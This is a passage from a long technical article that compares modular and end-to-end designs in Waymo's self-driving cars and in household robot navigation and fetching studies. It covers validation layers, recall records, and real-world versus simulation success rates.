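The value of such a check depends on whether it fails in the same situations as the planner. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles, and the check misses one in 100 of these. The car would then follow a dangerous path once every 10 million miles. Now suppose that a tenth of the dangerous paths are caused by something that neither the planner nor the check can detect. The check misses all of those and still misses one in 100 of the rest, for a total of 10.9%. The car then follows a dangerous path about once every 920,000 miles, which is about eleven times as often.

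Waymo calls the layer independent, but its posts leave this unclear. The December post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the world decoder's outputs and says the readable objects make validation possible. Both the signals and the objects come from the model that the layer is supposed to check. Neither post explains whether the layer also uses the sensor data directly.

A validation layer can also be too strict, and blocking good paths would cause the same kind of trouble as the false alarms in Uber's software. Stopping isn't always safe, particularly on a freeway. Waymo doesn't say in its posts how many paths the layer rejects, how often it is right, or what the car does after a rejection.

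### The dispute over one network

Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". He said that even the best AI models still hallucinate, meaning they produce false output with apparent confidence, and that a car on the road can't try again the way a chatbot user can.

The most useful published support for this comes from Waymo's own attempt to build such a system. EMMA, a research model based on Gemini, turned camera images directly into planned paths, lists of objects and road maps. Waymo's researchers found that it reasoned poorly about space and needed too much computing to run in real cars, according to Understanding AI. This is good evidence against putting a large language model in sole charge of a car, but weaker evidence against single networks in general. A single network need not be slow, since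 Tesla's issues 36 commands a second.

Wayve, a British start-up, argues that its single network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions. Wayve and Tesla also cite the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple designs with more data and computing have often beaten designs with more human knowledge built in. Axios groups Waabi, a Canadian self-driving company, with them. EMMA gives their approach some support, as it suggests that models built on language models handle complicated scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic around a crash, much better than a traditional modular system.

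To test a claim about adapting to new places, researchers would have to start both designs in an unfamiliar city with the same sensors and the same amount of local data, then count the miles each needed to reach a given failure rate. The companies don't base their public arguments on such a comparison. Waymo already serves more than ten cities, so its design can clearly work in new places, though the company maps them in detail first.

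Each side would profit from winning the argument. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour a company with years of testing. Wayve raised $1 billion on the promise of a radically different approach, and optimism about self-driving has lifted Tesla's share price.

People with less at stake tend to see both advantages and dangers in single networks, though the views below are expert opinions rather than test results. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Yoshida in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that end-to-end learning takes much less work to get the first 90% of driving right, because companies need fewer people to label objects or write glue code. But he also called it "dangerous for safety". Mauricio Muñoz, an engineer at AI Sweden, said in the same article that finding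 the cause of a failure becomes almost impossible, and that one big network has more opportunities to learn misleading shortcuts.

Timothy Lee, who writes Understanding AI, thinks Waymo's design is closer to Tesla's and Wayve's than either side admits. He argues that if Waymo removed its fast encoder, the remaining model would be very similar to theirs. Wayve has described an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem that can take in data from additional sensors, which Lee thinks sounds a little like Waymo's encoder. He expects Wayve to need more parts of this kind as it prepares for commercial service.

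Lee is persuasive about training, since all three companies now train their networks on the final driving decision. But his comparison leaves out the validation layer, a separate check that can overrule the network. Adding that check could change how a car drives even if its network were trained the same way.

### The safety record

Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March. It compared their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

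| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% fewer |
| Airbag deployment | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 82% fewer |

A newer company figure for serious crashes is 95%, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

These are Waymo's own analyses, but an earlier one, covering 56.7 million miles, passed peer review and was accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per mile was falling.

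This is much better evidence than Tesla has for its supervised software, because nobody in the car could prevent a crash, but it still rests on a small number of serious crashes. According to Waymo's safety site, the 94% reduction amounts to 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had about 50. Even if the human rate is exactly right, 3 crashes are consistent with a true reduction anywhere from about 82%, which would still be a large improvement, to about 99%.

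The record also comes mostly from a few places, with Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles supplying nine-tenths of the miles. An earlier version of Waymo's site describes the human benchmarks as covering surface streets, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeways. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have similarly objected that the cars drive on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

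Waymo's record also covers more than one design, because the company changed its software repeatedly over those miles. Koopman told Yoshida that a Waymo car driven by end-to-end AI would be "a completely different vehicle", and that anyone who assumed the old safety data carried over would be making "a really suspect claim". The same caution applies to each large change of model. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, so their record doesn't isolate the architecture's contribution.

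### Eight recalls

US manufacturers have to report safety defects to NHTSA. Waymo filed at least eight recalls between February 2024 and November 2026. The remedy was usually a software update, which the company had often installed before filing.

| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup truck under tow | Wrong prediction of its movement |
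| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Low "damage score" and a gap in the map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains | Poor detection or response |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Car judged that it was in the way |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into a flooded road | Car slowed but did not stop |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Wrong priorities, or zone not recognised |
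| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No final remedy yet |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Ignored an officer's earlier stop signal | Signal not retained |

The first recall followed two collisions in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. One Waymo car hit the pickup, and another hit it several minutes later. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo's software may have predicted the pickup's motion wrongly.

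According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the pole crash needed four conditions at once. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, where the map showed no hard edge. The perception system had given it a low damage score, presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. The car's path led through the pole because the car was pulling over, and there was nothing else nearby to avoid. Where the map showed a hard edge, the car would have kept clear of a pole whatever its score, so a good map could hide the faulty score. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on Koopman's blog, asks how poles could get a low damage score without anyone noticing in review, simulation or road tests.

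Gates and chains caused more collisions than any other problem on the list. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) reports 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. The software either detected the barriers poorly or responded poorly to what it detected.

The school-bus recall is a clear case of entanglement. Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or other priority vehicle. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that the old feature hadn't caused this behaviour until the prediction method changed. It doesn't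 report whether the new predictions were more accurate overall, so it's unclear whether this was a self-defeating improvement of the kind that Wu and colleagues demonstrated.

Waymo updated every car by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had come after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The NTSB is also investigating the incidents in Austin, Texas.

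The flood recall followed an incident involving one empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo's interim remedy was to keep cars away from places and weather where such floods were likely.

Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway closures both before and after a software repair. In April 2026, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo changed the software and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. Rivers reports eight more incidents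 with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November after incidents involving closed lanes in construction zones. The state's vehicle department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in other states too. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents.

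The last recall concerns an officer directing traffic by hand in May 2026. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report on the filing, a Waymo car recognised the officer's stop signal and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the way ahead looked clear, the car set off without a new signal and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction. The car lost the instruction when the officer passed out of view, much as Uber's software in Tempe lost a pedestrian's history when her label changed.

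### How failures get past the validation layer

Waymo hasn't said when it first installed the validation layer, so some of the early failures may predate it. The 2026 failures came after the company had described the layer as part of its cars, and they suggest several ways a bad path could get past it.

If the encoder doesn't recognise a construction zone, a check that relies on the same encoder will treat the zone as an ordinary open lane. The path through it may be smooth, within the speed limit and clear of every listed object. A check with its own sensor data could still miss the zone unless it can interpret the cones, since a gap between them is wide enough to drive through and contains nothing to hit.

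On the flooded road, the car detected the water but responded poorly, and the check allowed the response. Perhaps the check had no rule about deep water, or treated the lower speed as sufficient. More accurate detection wouldn't fix either problem. Engineers would have to add a stricter rule, which might make the car stop at puddles.

Traffic laws raise a similar difficulty. A rule against passing a stopped school bus is easy to write, but the check can apply it only if its input shows that the stop arm is out. An officer's signal is harder, because the check has to retain the instruction after the signal is no longer visible. Waymo also gives police hand signals as an example of a scene that calls for a vision-language model, so having one in the car didn't guarantee the right behaviour.

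Most of these failures caused little or no injury. One explanation may be that the check is good at blocking paths toward people and vehicles but allows unobstructed paths that are wrong for some other reason. The low crash rate could equally come from good planning, with the check rarely needed.

Running the same software in every car adds a risk that the check doesn't remove. If the planner and its check share a weakness, every car in the fleet has it, whereas one human driver's mistake usually isn't repeated by others. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars entered the closed lanes, and in Phoenix a second car hit the pickup that another had just struck.

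## Three ways for a robot to find objects in six homes

Tesla's and Waymo's records can't show which design works better, because their cars differ in more than software. Researchers can compare designs more fairly on a household robot by running different software on the same machine. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds of software this way in six homes.

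The robot was a Stretch, a slim wheeled machine with a camera that records colour and depth. For each search, it started in an unfamiliar home and was given one of six kinds of object to find: chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. At each step it could move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or stop. A search succeeded if the robot chose to stop within a metre of an object of that kind, after at most 200 steps and 20 collisions. Each method ran the same 60 searches, eight to eleven per home, and the experiment took about 45 hours in total.

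### Two stacks and one network

The first two methods, which the paper calls classical and modular, share most of their parts. In both, a ready-made network trained on ordinary photographs labels the pixels that belong to objects such as chairs and beds. Code then uses the depth readings and the robot's position to transfer these labels to a floor plan made of 5 cm squares, which also shows obstacles and explored areas. If the target is on the map, the robot drives to it. If not, an exploration component picks somewhere to look, and an ordinary path planner plans the moves again after every step.

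The two methods differ only in the explorer. The classical explorer follows a hand-written rule to go to the nearest edge of the unexplored area, whatever the target is. The modular explorer is a network that takes the map and the target's name and picks a destination every 25 steps. It learned by trial and error in simulated homes, so it could pick up patterns such as where toilets tend to be.

At each step, the end-to-end network takes the colour image, the depth image and a version of the image with the objects labelled, combines them with its memory of earlier steps, and outputs the next move. It does not build a map. It learned from 80,000 searches people carried out in simulated homes. The network that supplied the labels stayed fixed during this training, so "end-to-end" is slightly inaccurate.

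In one search for a couch about 8 metres away, the modular system reached it in roughly 80 steps. The classical system took 181 steps, including a detour through the kitchen, and the end-to-end network reached its limit of 20 collisions before getting there.

### Success in simulation and in real homes

| Method | Simulation | Six homes | 95% confidence interval for the homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% (48 of 60) | 68–88% |
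| Modular | 81% | 90% (54 of 60) | 80–95% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% (14 of 60) | 14–35% |

In the end-to-end row, the 77% in simulation and the 23% in the homes come from two different networks. For the six homes, Gervet and colleagues used a version that had done better than the first in a trial in one home but had scored only 48% in simulation. Its score therefore fell from 48% to 23%, a loss of about half.

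The confidence intervals are calculated as if the searches were independent, but searches in the same home tend to succeed or fail together because they share lighting, furniture, doorways and mirrors. The classical system, for example, succeeded in all eight searches in one home but only six of eleven in another. Sixty searches in six homes provide less information about homes in general than 60 searches in 60 homes would, so intervals that accounted for this would be wider.

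Even so, the modular system beat the end-to-end network in every home. If the two were equally good and the result in each home were a coin toss, one or the other would win in all six only about 3% of the time.

The modular system's lead over the classical one is much less certain. In ten of the 60 searches, one system succeeded and the other failed, and the modular system succeeded in eight of those ten. Ten coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. Most of the success in this experiment may have come from the parts that the two systems share.

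### Why the map transferred and the images did not

The modular system's map shows a couch as a patch of squares marked "couch", whether the home is simulated or real. The explorer can therefore use what it learned in simulation, even though simulated images look noticeably different from real ones.

Gervet and colleagues measured this difference with networks that label objects. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network trained on real photographs scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones. A network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images but only 0.10 on real ones. The end-to-end network depends on such images at every step of a long search, so its errors can build up.

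The researchers also scanned one of the homes to make a simulated copy, and tested four versions of the end-to-end network on the same ten searches in both the real home and the copy.

| Version | Camera settings in training | Source of object labels | Training | Simulation benchmark | Copy of the home | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark's | Simulated images | Imitation, then trial and error | 77% | 80% | 0% |
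| 2 | Robot's | Simulated images | Imitation, then trial and error | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| 3 | Robot's | Real photographs | Imitation, then trial and error | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| 4 | Robot's | Real photographs | Imitation only | 48% | 50% | 30% |

The version that scored highest in simulation never succeeded in the real home, while the one that scored lowest did best there. Gervet and colleagues conclude that design choices that raise simulation scores can make a network depend on quirks of the simulator. The ranking is weak evidence, because the difference between three successes in ten and none could easily be luck. The evidence for a drop from the copy to the real home is much stronger. Version 2, which had trained with the robot's own camera settings, succeeded seven times in the copy and never in the home.

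The real robot's depth readings were also noisier than the simulator's, and its moves were less exact, so images may not be the whole explanation. The modular system had the same hardware but could replan to correct for inexact moves. A more direct test would give the end-to-end network the labelled images without the colour ones, which Gervet and colleagues left for later work.

### Doorways, screens and failures to stop

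Depth errors caused five of the modular system's six failures. In three, the depth readings were too noisy. For example, when the robot approaches a door at an angle, noise can fill the doorway on the map and make the room behind it unreachable. In the other two, a reflective television screen gave false depth readings, and the robot exceeded its collision limit. In the sixth failure, the robot did not explore the right place in time. The classical system also failed once because of a mirror. Such reflections can put a second bed on the map where there is a wall.

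The object-labelling network caused none of the modular system's failures in the homes, but it was the largest cause of failure in simulation, where depth readings were perfect and the scanned furniture was sometimes unrecognisable. A team that relied on the simulator would have spent its time improving the wrong component. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) reports 66 real trials of a newer modular system and lists synchronisation, locomotion and sensor noise as other problems that do not show up in simulation datasets.

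Missing labels in the benchmark also make the simulation scores less reliable. Automatic scoring gave the modular system 67%, but the researchers raised this to 81% after finding 157 episodes in which the robot had reached a genuine target object that was not labeled.

The end-to-end network failed 46 times. It often detected the target but didn't stop near it. In one search it detected the toilet, then headed back toward the living room. It also returned to places it had already searched, such as the kitchen when it was looking for a television. In 18 of the failures, the robot collided more than 20 times.

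Engineers could find the blocked doorway by looking at the modular system's map. Gervet and colleagues write that with the end-to-end network, the only remedy was to make the robot's inputs as similar as possible to the training inputs.

### GOAT: more homes and a repaired component

In *GOAT*, Chang, Gervet and colleagues (2023) developed the modular design further and ran it on Spot, a four-legged robot, in nine homes. The robot had to reach one object after another, for a total of 675 goals across 15 kinds of object. Some goals named only a category, while others specified a particular object by photograph or by description, such as the potted plant next to the couch. GOAT reached 83% of the goals: 94% of the categories, 86% of the photographed objects and 68% of the described ones.

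GOAT's main addition was a memory that stores pictures of each object the robot passes, along with the object's location. Success rose from 60% on the first goal in a home to 90% from the fifth goal on. When the researchers erased the memory after every goal, success at finding objects by category fell from 94% to 76%. The robot in the 2022 experiment also started each search with an empty map, so its 90% success rate isn't directly comparable to GOAT's 94%.

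GOAT also had a remedy for the main fault found in 2022. Where the depth camera gets no reading, for instance from a shiny surface, a separate network estimates depth from the colour image. Its estimates show which points are farther away but not how far in metres, so code fits them to the pixels where the camera did get a reading. If $D_i$ is the measured depth at pixel $i$ and $X_i$ the network's estimate, the code finds the scale $A$ and offset $b$ that minimise

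$$\sum_i (D_i - A X_i - b)^2$$

and fills each gap with $A X_i + b$. The engineers could add this step without retraining the object detector or the planner. The published comparisons don't isolate how much it helped.

GOAT went back to the classical system's hand-written rule for exploration, which fits the weak evidence for the learned explorer in 2022. To detect objects, the team kept a 2017 network design because newer designs that accept any word as a target proved less reliable.

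Chang and colleagues did not run an end-to-end network for comparison. They argued that such networks would need new data and retraining for every new robot body.

### Larger networks trained in simulation

Both that argument and the poor result from 2022 now look too pessimistic about single networks. In *PoliFormer*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a larger network that takes only colour images and a written goal and outputs moves. They trained it for hundreds of millions of steps in 150,000 computer-generated houses and no real ones. On a Stretch robot in an unfamiliar real house, it succeeded in 15 of 18 searches (83%), compared with 85.5% in simulation. On a smaller robot, a separately trained version succeeded in 12 of 15.

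With so few searches, the true rate on the Stretch could be from about 61% to 94%, but a drop as large as the one in 2022 would have been obvious. One likely reason for the better result is that PoliFormer uses a powerful ready-made vision network, which the researchers kept frozen so that training couldn't adapt it to simulated images. Trial-and-error training seemed to hurt in 2022 but did no obvious harm here.

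Adding a narrow component could still help. SPOC, an earlier network of the same general type, succeeded in half of the searches on the Stretch, and in 83% when a separate object detector gave it a box around the target. Adding the detector to PoliFormer raised its successes from 15 to 16.

In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) trained one network to work across different robot bodies, using a million randomly generated simulated bodies that varied in size, turning point and cameras. The network averaged 72.1% success in simulation and 78.9% across four real robots it had never trained on.

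These results show that a network that turns images into movement can transfer from simulation to real homes. Neither team repeated the six-home comparison, so the results don't show that such a network would beat a modular system. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) still lists the move from simulation to reality as a major weakness of end-to-end methods.

### Large navigation models in 2025 and 2026

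More recent systems build on vision-language models, like the one Waymo uses to interpret unusual scenes. Their real-world scores vary widely, largely because their tasks differ. In *FloorPlan-VLN* (2026), a robot had to follow a floor plan across several areas of a real building. The better of two models succeeded in only 6 of 25 attempts (24%), but it did almost as poorly in simulation (28.8%).

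*Embodied-Navigator* (2026) reports a score of 60% across a range of indoor and outdoor trips, compared with 49% and 53% for two other large models on the same robot. *InsightMap* (2026) tested a model that has an explicit description of where things are. It succeeded in 95% of trials in a hallway, 90% in a laboratory and 65% in an office, while a rival without that description succeeded in 75%, 70% and 20%. Each of these rates comes from only 20 trials, but the gap in the office is too large to be luck. Both papers tested travel to a given place or along a described route, which is easier in one respect than finding an object, because the robot is told where to go.

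Success rates can also hide poor navigation, because a robot that knocks over a lamp on its way to the couch still counts as successful. In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested five navigation models on two robots in five real environments. They warn that success rates hide collisions and sensitivity to conditions such as glare.

Even very capable general models can search inefficiently. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested OpenAI's general model on object search in two sets of simulated buildings. The model succeeded in 41 of 50 searches in the first set and 28 of 50 in the second, but scored only 44% and 22% on a measure that also penalises detours.

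One of the failures from 2022 has also persisted. In *GG-Nav*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 373 failed searches by a large navigation model in simulation. In 68% of these searches, the target had appeared in the robot's camera images, often only briefly and in images that the model skipped to save time. In a fifth of the failures, the model had detected the target but didn't stop close enough to it.

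To fix this, they trained a model to check the skipped images and write down a box and an identity number for each possible target before choosing a move. The boxes and numbers cut stopping errors by about half on average. They resemble the object lists that pass between components in a stack, but a single model both writes and uses them. On a standard simulated search test, the new model scored 72.3%, against 63.6% for an older modular system. It also beat the earlier large model on a real four-legged robot.

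The gap between simulation and reality has therefore narrowed a great deal since 2022, and for some networks it has almost disappeared. None of these studies ran both designs in those six homes or in comparable ones, so it is unknown whether a large model would now beat the modular system there.

The two designs are also less distinct than they were. Large models are slow, and *RTNav* (2026) notes that the time per decision has grown by orders of magnitude as models have got bigger. Many systems therefore use the large model only to choose where to go, and leave the movement to conventional code. In *IntentNav* (2026), the model takes about a second to pick a point on a map, and separate software detects objects, tracks the robot's position and drives. The same trained model ran on a wheeled robot, a four-legged one and a humanoid, in ten real settings. Most failures came from missed detections,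 errors in the robot's estimated position and trouble planning paths through tight passages, rather than from the large model's decisions about where to search.

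## OK-Robot: a household robot made from ready-made models

The robots in the six-home experiment only had to stop near a couch or a toilet. To fetch something, a robot also has to grasp it, carry it and put it down, which makes the chain longer. Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024), in *OK-Robot*, built a robot that does all this using only models other people had already trained. They chose the models and wrote the code that connects them. They also published a list of every attempt in ten homes, so readers can work out how reliable each stage was.

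### From a phone video to a searchable map

The robot is a Stretch, the same kind used in the six homes, with a two-fingered gripper on its arm. A user might tell it to pick up the purple shampoo and drop it on the white rack.

| Step | Learned models | Hand-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Find the objects in a scan of the room | OWL-ViT, Segment Anything, CLIP | None |
| Store and look up their locations | CLIP | VoxelMap |
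| Drive to the object | None | Position score, A* route planner |
| Propose grasps | AnyGrasp | None |
| Choose a grasp | LangSam | Grasp score |
| Put the object down | LangSam | Rule for the release height |

First, a person films the room with an iPhone, which takes less than a minute. The phone records colour, depth and its own position for each image. OWL-ViT, a detector that can look for any object described in words, then draws boxes around the objects it finds in each image. Here it searches for a fixed list of about 200 household items, such as shower heads and soy sauce. Segment Anything then trims each box to the object's outline.

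CLIP turns the picture of each object into a vector. It can also turn words into vectors, and its training gave pictures and matching descriptions similar vectors. Code stores the picture vectors in VoxelMap, a three-dimensional map of the room made of 5 cm cubes. When several detections fall in the same cube, the code averages their vectors, giving more weight to detections with higher confidence scores.

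To find the shampoo, CLIP turns the words "purple shampoo" into a vector $q$, and the code picks the cube whose vector $v$ gives the largest dot product:

$$q \cdot v = \sum_i q_i v_i$$

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If $q$ is (0.8, 0.6), a cube with the vector (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and a cube with (1, 0) scores 0.8, so the robot goes to the first cube.

A user can also say where the object is, as in "the red bottle on the white rack". The code finds the ten cubes that best match the bottle and the fifty that best match the rack, then picks the bottle cube closest to any rack cube. Because this treats "on" as "near", the code could pick a red bottle on the floor beside the rack.

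### Parking, grasping and letting go

OK-Robot has to park within arm's reach of the object and still leave room for the gripper. Its code scores each possible position and picks the one with the lowest score. The score is the distance to the object, plus eight points for every unit closer than 40 and a small penalty near obstacles. If the units are centimetres, which seems likely from their size, clear spots 30, 40 and 60 cm from the object score 110, 40 and 60 respectively. A standard route-finding algorithm called A* then plans a path that stays at least 20 cm from anything solid.

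Once the robot has parked, it points its head camera at the stored location and takes a colour and depth image. AnyGrasp proposes grasps for everything in view and scores how promising each one is. It doesn't use the user's request, so a second network, LangSam, outlines the shampoo in the image, and the code discards every grasp outside the outline.

The code then adjusts the score $S$ of each remaining grasp:

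$$S - \frac{\theta^4}{10}$$

Here $\theta$ is the grasp's tilt away from horizontal, apparently in radians. Because $\theta$ is raised to the fourth power, small tilts barely lower the score. A tilt of 30 degrees subtracts less than 0.01 and one of 45 degrees about 0.04, but a grasp from straight above loses 0.61. If AnyGrasp scores a grasp from above at 0.9 and a horizontal one at 0.4, the adjusted scores are 0.29 and 0.40, so the robot reaches in from the side.

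This rule compensates for the robot's camera and arm drifting slightly out of alignment as people move it from home to home. Liu and colleagues found that horizontal grasps still worked with a small misalignment, but vertical ones needed better calibration. Someone using AnyGrasp on a precisely calibrated factory arm would probably want to delete the rule, because it can reject the grasp that the model rates highest.

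The gripper pauses 20, 8 and then 4 cm from the object before closing, so that it doesn't knock over anything light. The robot tucks the object against its body, drives to the rack and uses LangSam again to outline the rack. Code finds the middle of the rack, moves the gripper 20 cm above the highest point nearby and opens it.

Ready-made models do not always work outside the conditions they were made for. In three lab rooms, Liu and colleagues compared AnyGrasp with two other learned grasping models and a hand-written rule that always grasps from above. AnyGrasp did almost 50% better than the next best method, the hand-written rule. Contact-GraspNet, one of the other learned models, was trained on tabletop scenes from a fixed camera position and gave no meaningful grasps when the camera moved.

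### 171 attempts in ten homes

The researchers took the robot to ten homes in New York that it had never been in. In each home, they chose objects that were already there and would fit in the gripper. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, worded each request, so the researchers couldn't pick phrases that happened to work.

OK-Robot completed 58.5% of 171 attempts. The published results range from 5 successes in 17 attempts in one home to 14 in 17 in another. Because the results vary so much across only ten homes, the average success rate in similar homes could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 70%.

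The success rate includes, as failures, objects that the robot never tried to fetch. Before the robot moved, the researchers looked up every object in its memory and set aside those that the memory could not locate properly. The appendix lists these as 26 "navigation failures" among the 171 attempts. Excluding them would have raised the success rate to 69%.

The researchers then tidied each home twice and repeated the test after each round. Both times, they cleared clutter, moved objects to more accessible places and excluded some objects from the test, including ambiguous ones.

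| Condition of the homes | Success | Navigation failures | Grasping failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 58.5% | 15% | 25% |
| After the first clean-up | 71% | 12% | 16% |
| After the second clean-up | 82.4% | 4% | 13% |

Failures to put the object down stayed at around 1 or 2% throughout.

Most of the rise in the last row seems to come from leaving out difficult objects, not from tidying. Only about half of the original objects were still in the test by then. According to the appendix, the robot had already succeeded with those objects about three-quarters of the time (67 of 88) in the untidied homes, compared with only about 40% for the objects left out. These figures suggest that tidying and better requests added perhaps six points. That estimate is rough, and it understates the effect of tidying if the researchers tended to keep objects the robot had succeeded with by luck.

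### What went wrong

Across all three rounds, the robot failed most often because the memory returned the wrong object (9.3%). Small changes in wording could determine whether the memory found the right one. It located a "fast-food french fries container" but not a "McDonalds french fries container", and a "grey eyeglass box" but not a "grey eye glass box". Rooms with several similar objects caused the most trouble. Liu and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the user to confirm the object before it sets off.

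The second most common cause of failure (8.0%) was a grasp that the robot could not carry out well. AnyGrasp works from a single view and was designed for a different gripper, so some of the grasps it proposed were beyond the arm's reach or required bending the arm's joints too far. Transparent objects gave poor depth readings, and round ones slipped unless the fingers closed exactly across the middle. Books and chocolate bars lying flat were difficult for any two-fingered gripper. In other cases the grasp was good but the arm hit something on the way, because it follows the same approach path every time without checking for obstacles.

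Problems with the robot itself came third (7.5%). The arm can lift only 1 kg at full stretch, too little for a full bottle of dish soap. It can't reach the middle of a bed, and the robot's small wheels sometimes catch where carpet meets bare floor. The same robot would still have these limits with better models or a single general model.

### The series rule with measured rates

If finding, grasping and placing were equally reliable, each would need to succeed about 84% of the time for an overall success rate of 58.5% ($0.84^3 \approx 0.59$). The appendix allows a better calculation.

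| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the object | 171 | 145 | 85% |
| Grasping it | 145 | 103 | 71% |
| Putting it down | 103 | 100 | 97% |

(The appendix seems to list 101 complete successes, but 58.5% of 171 is 100.)

Each rate covers only the attempts in which the earlier stages had succeeded, so multiplying them gives the exact overall success rate. The rates also imply that the robot would complete about 82% of its tasks with perfect grasping, but only about 69% with a perfect memory, assuming that the newly found objects were as easy to grasp as the others.

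Some of the failures attributed to grasping may have had other causes. The researchers checked the memory before the robot moved, so if it later parked in a bad position, they probably counted the failure as a failed grasp.

One failed stage ruins the whole task partly because OK-Robot's code runs the steps in a fixed order and never checks whether a step has worked. If the gripper misses the bottle, the robot can still tuck in its arm, drive to the white rack and open the empty gripper above it, whereas a person would reach for the bottle again.

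The memory has a similar flaw. It always returns the cube that matches best, even if the match is poor. If someone asks for a red cup in a home that has only a blue one, the robot may set off toward the blue one.

### The HomeRobot challenge

Such chains had performed badly in a 2023 competition. *HomeRobot* (2023) defined the task as finding any named object in an unfamiliar home and moving it to a named place. It supplied two starting systems, one with hand-written planners and one with skills learned by trial and error. According to *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report (Team KuzHum)* (2024), neither system exceeded 0.8% success with a real object detector. With perfect object outlines instead, the best result was 11.6%.

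Perfect outlines raised the best score about fourteenfold, but the robot still failed almost nine times out of ten. Replacing one component with a perfect version, as Nushi and colleagues did with captions, showed that detection was a serious problem and that the rest of the chain was no better.

Team KuzHum retrained the detector and the skill for putting objects down, and came third in the competition. Its system succeeded in only 2.8% of attempts on one of the test sets, though it also reached the final round on a real robot. According to Liu and colleagues, the winning system, also a stack, reached 33%, and OK-Robot's 58.5% is nearly 1.8 times that.

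That comparison is loose because OK-Robot worked in different homes with different objects. It also started with a map that a person had made by filming the room, while the competition's robots had to explore.

### A memory that notices when things move

OK-Robot's map never changes after the first scan, so if someone moves the shampoo to the bathroom, the robot will still look for it in the old place. Because OK-Robot is modular, *DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) could replace the map and keep the methods for grasping and putting down objects.

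DynaMem builds its map as the robot drives, and it deletes objects that have gone. Suppose the map has a mug 1.2 metres from the camera, but the camera now measures 1.9 metres in that direction. The mug would block that reading if it were still there, so the code removes the mug's cubes from the map. It does this only within 2 metres, because depth readings farther away are too noisy. The robot stops about every metre to look around, update the map and plan again.

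DynaMem can also report that it has not found an object. It first picks the most recent image in which the object might appear, and a separate detector, OWL-v2, searches that image. If OWL-v2 finds nothing, the robot explores instead of driving to the closest match.

In three lab rooms where the researchers kept moving objects, DynaMem completed 70% of 30 tasks and OK-Robot completed 30%. OK-Robot failed to find a moved object in 53.3% of its attempts, compared with 6.7% for DynaMem. The overall success rate improved slightly less than the rate of finding moved objects, because the robot sometimes reached an object but failed at a later step.

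A separate test on recorded data gives some idea of which change mattered. In this test, the system only had to give an object's location, or answer "not found" if the object was absent.

| Version of the memory | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full version | 70.6% |
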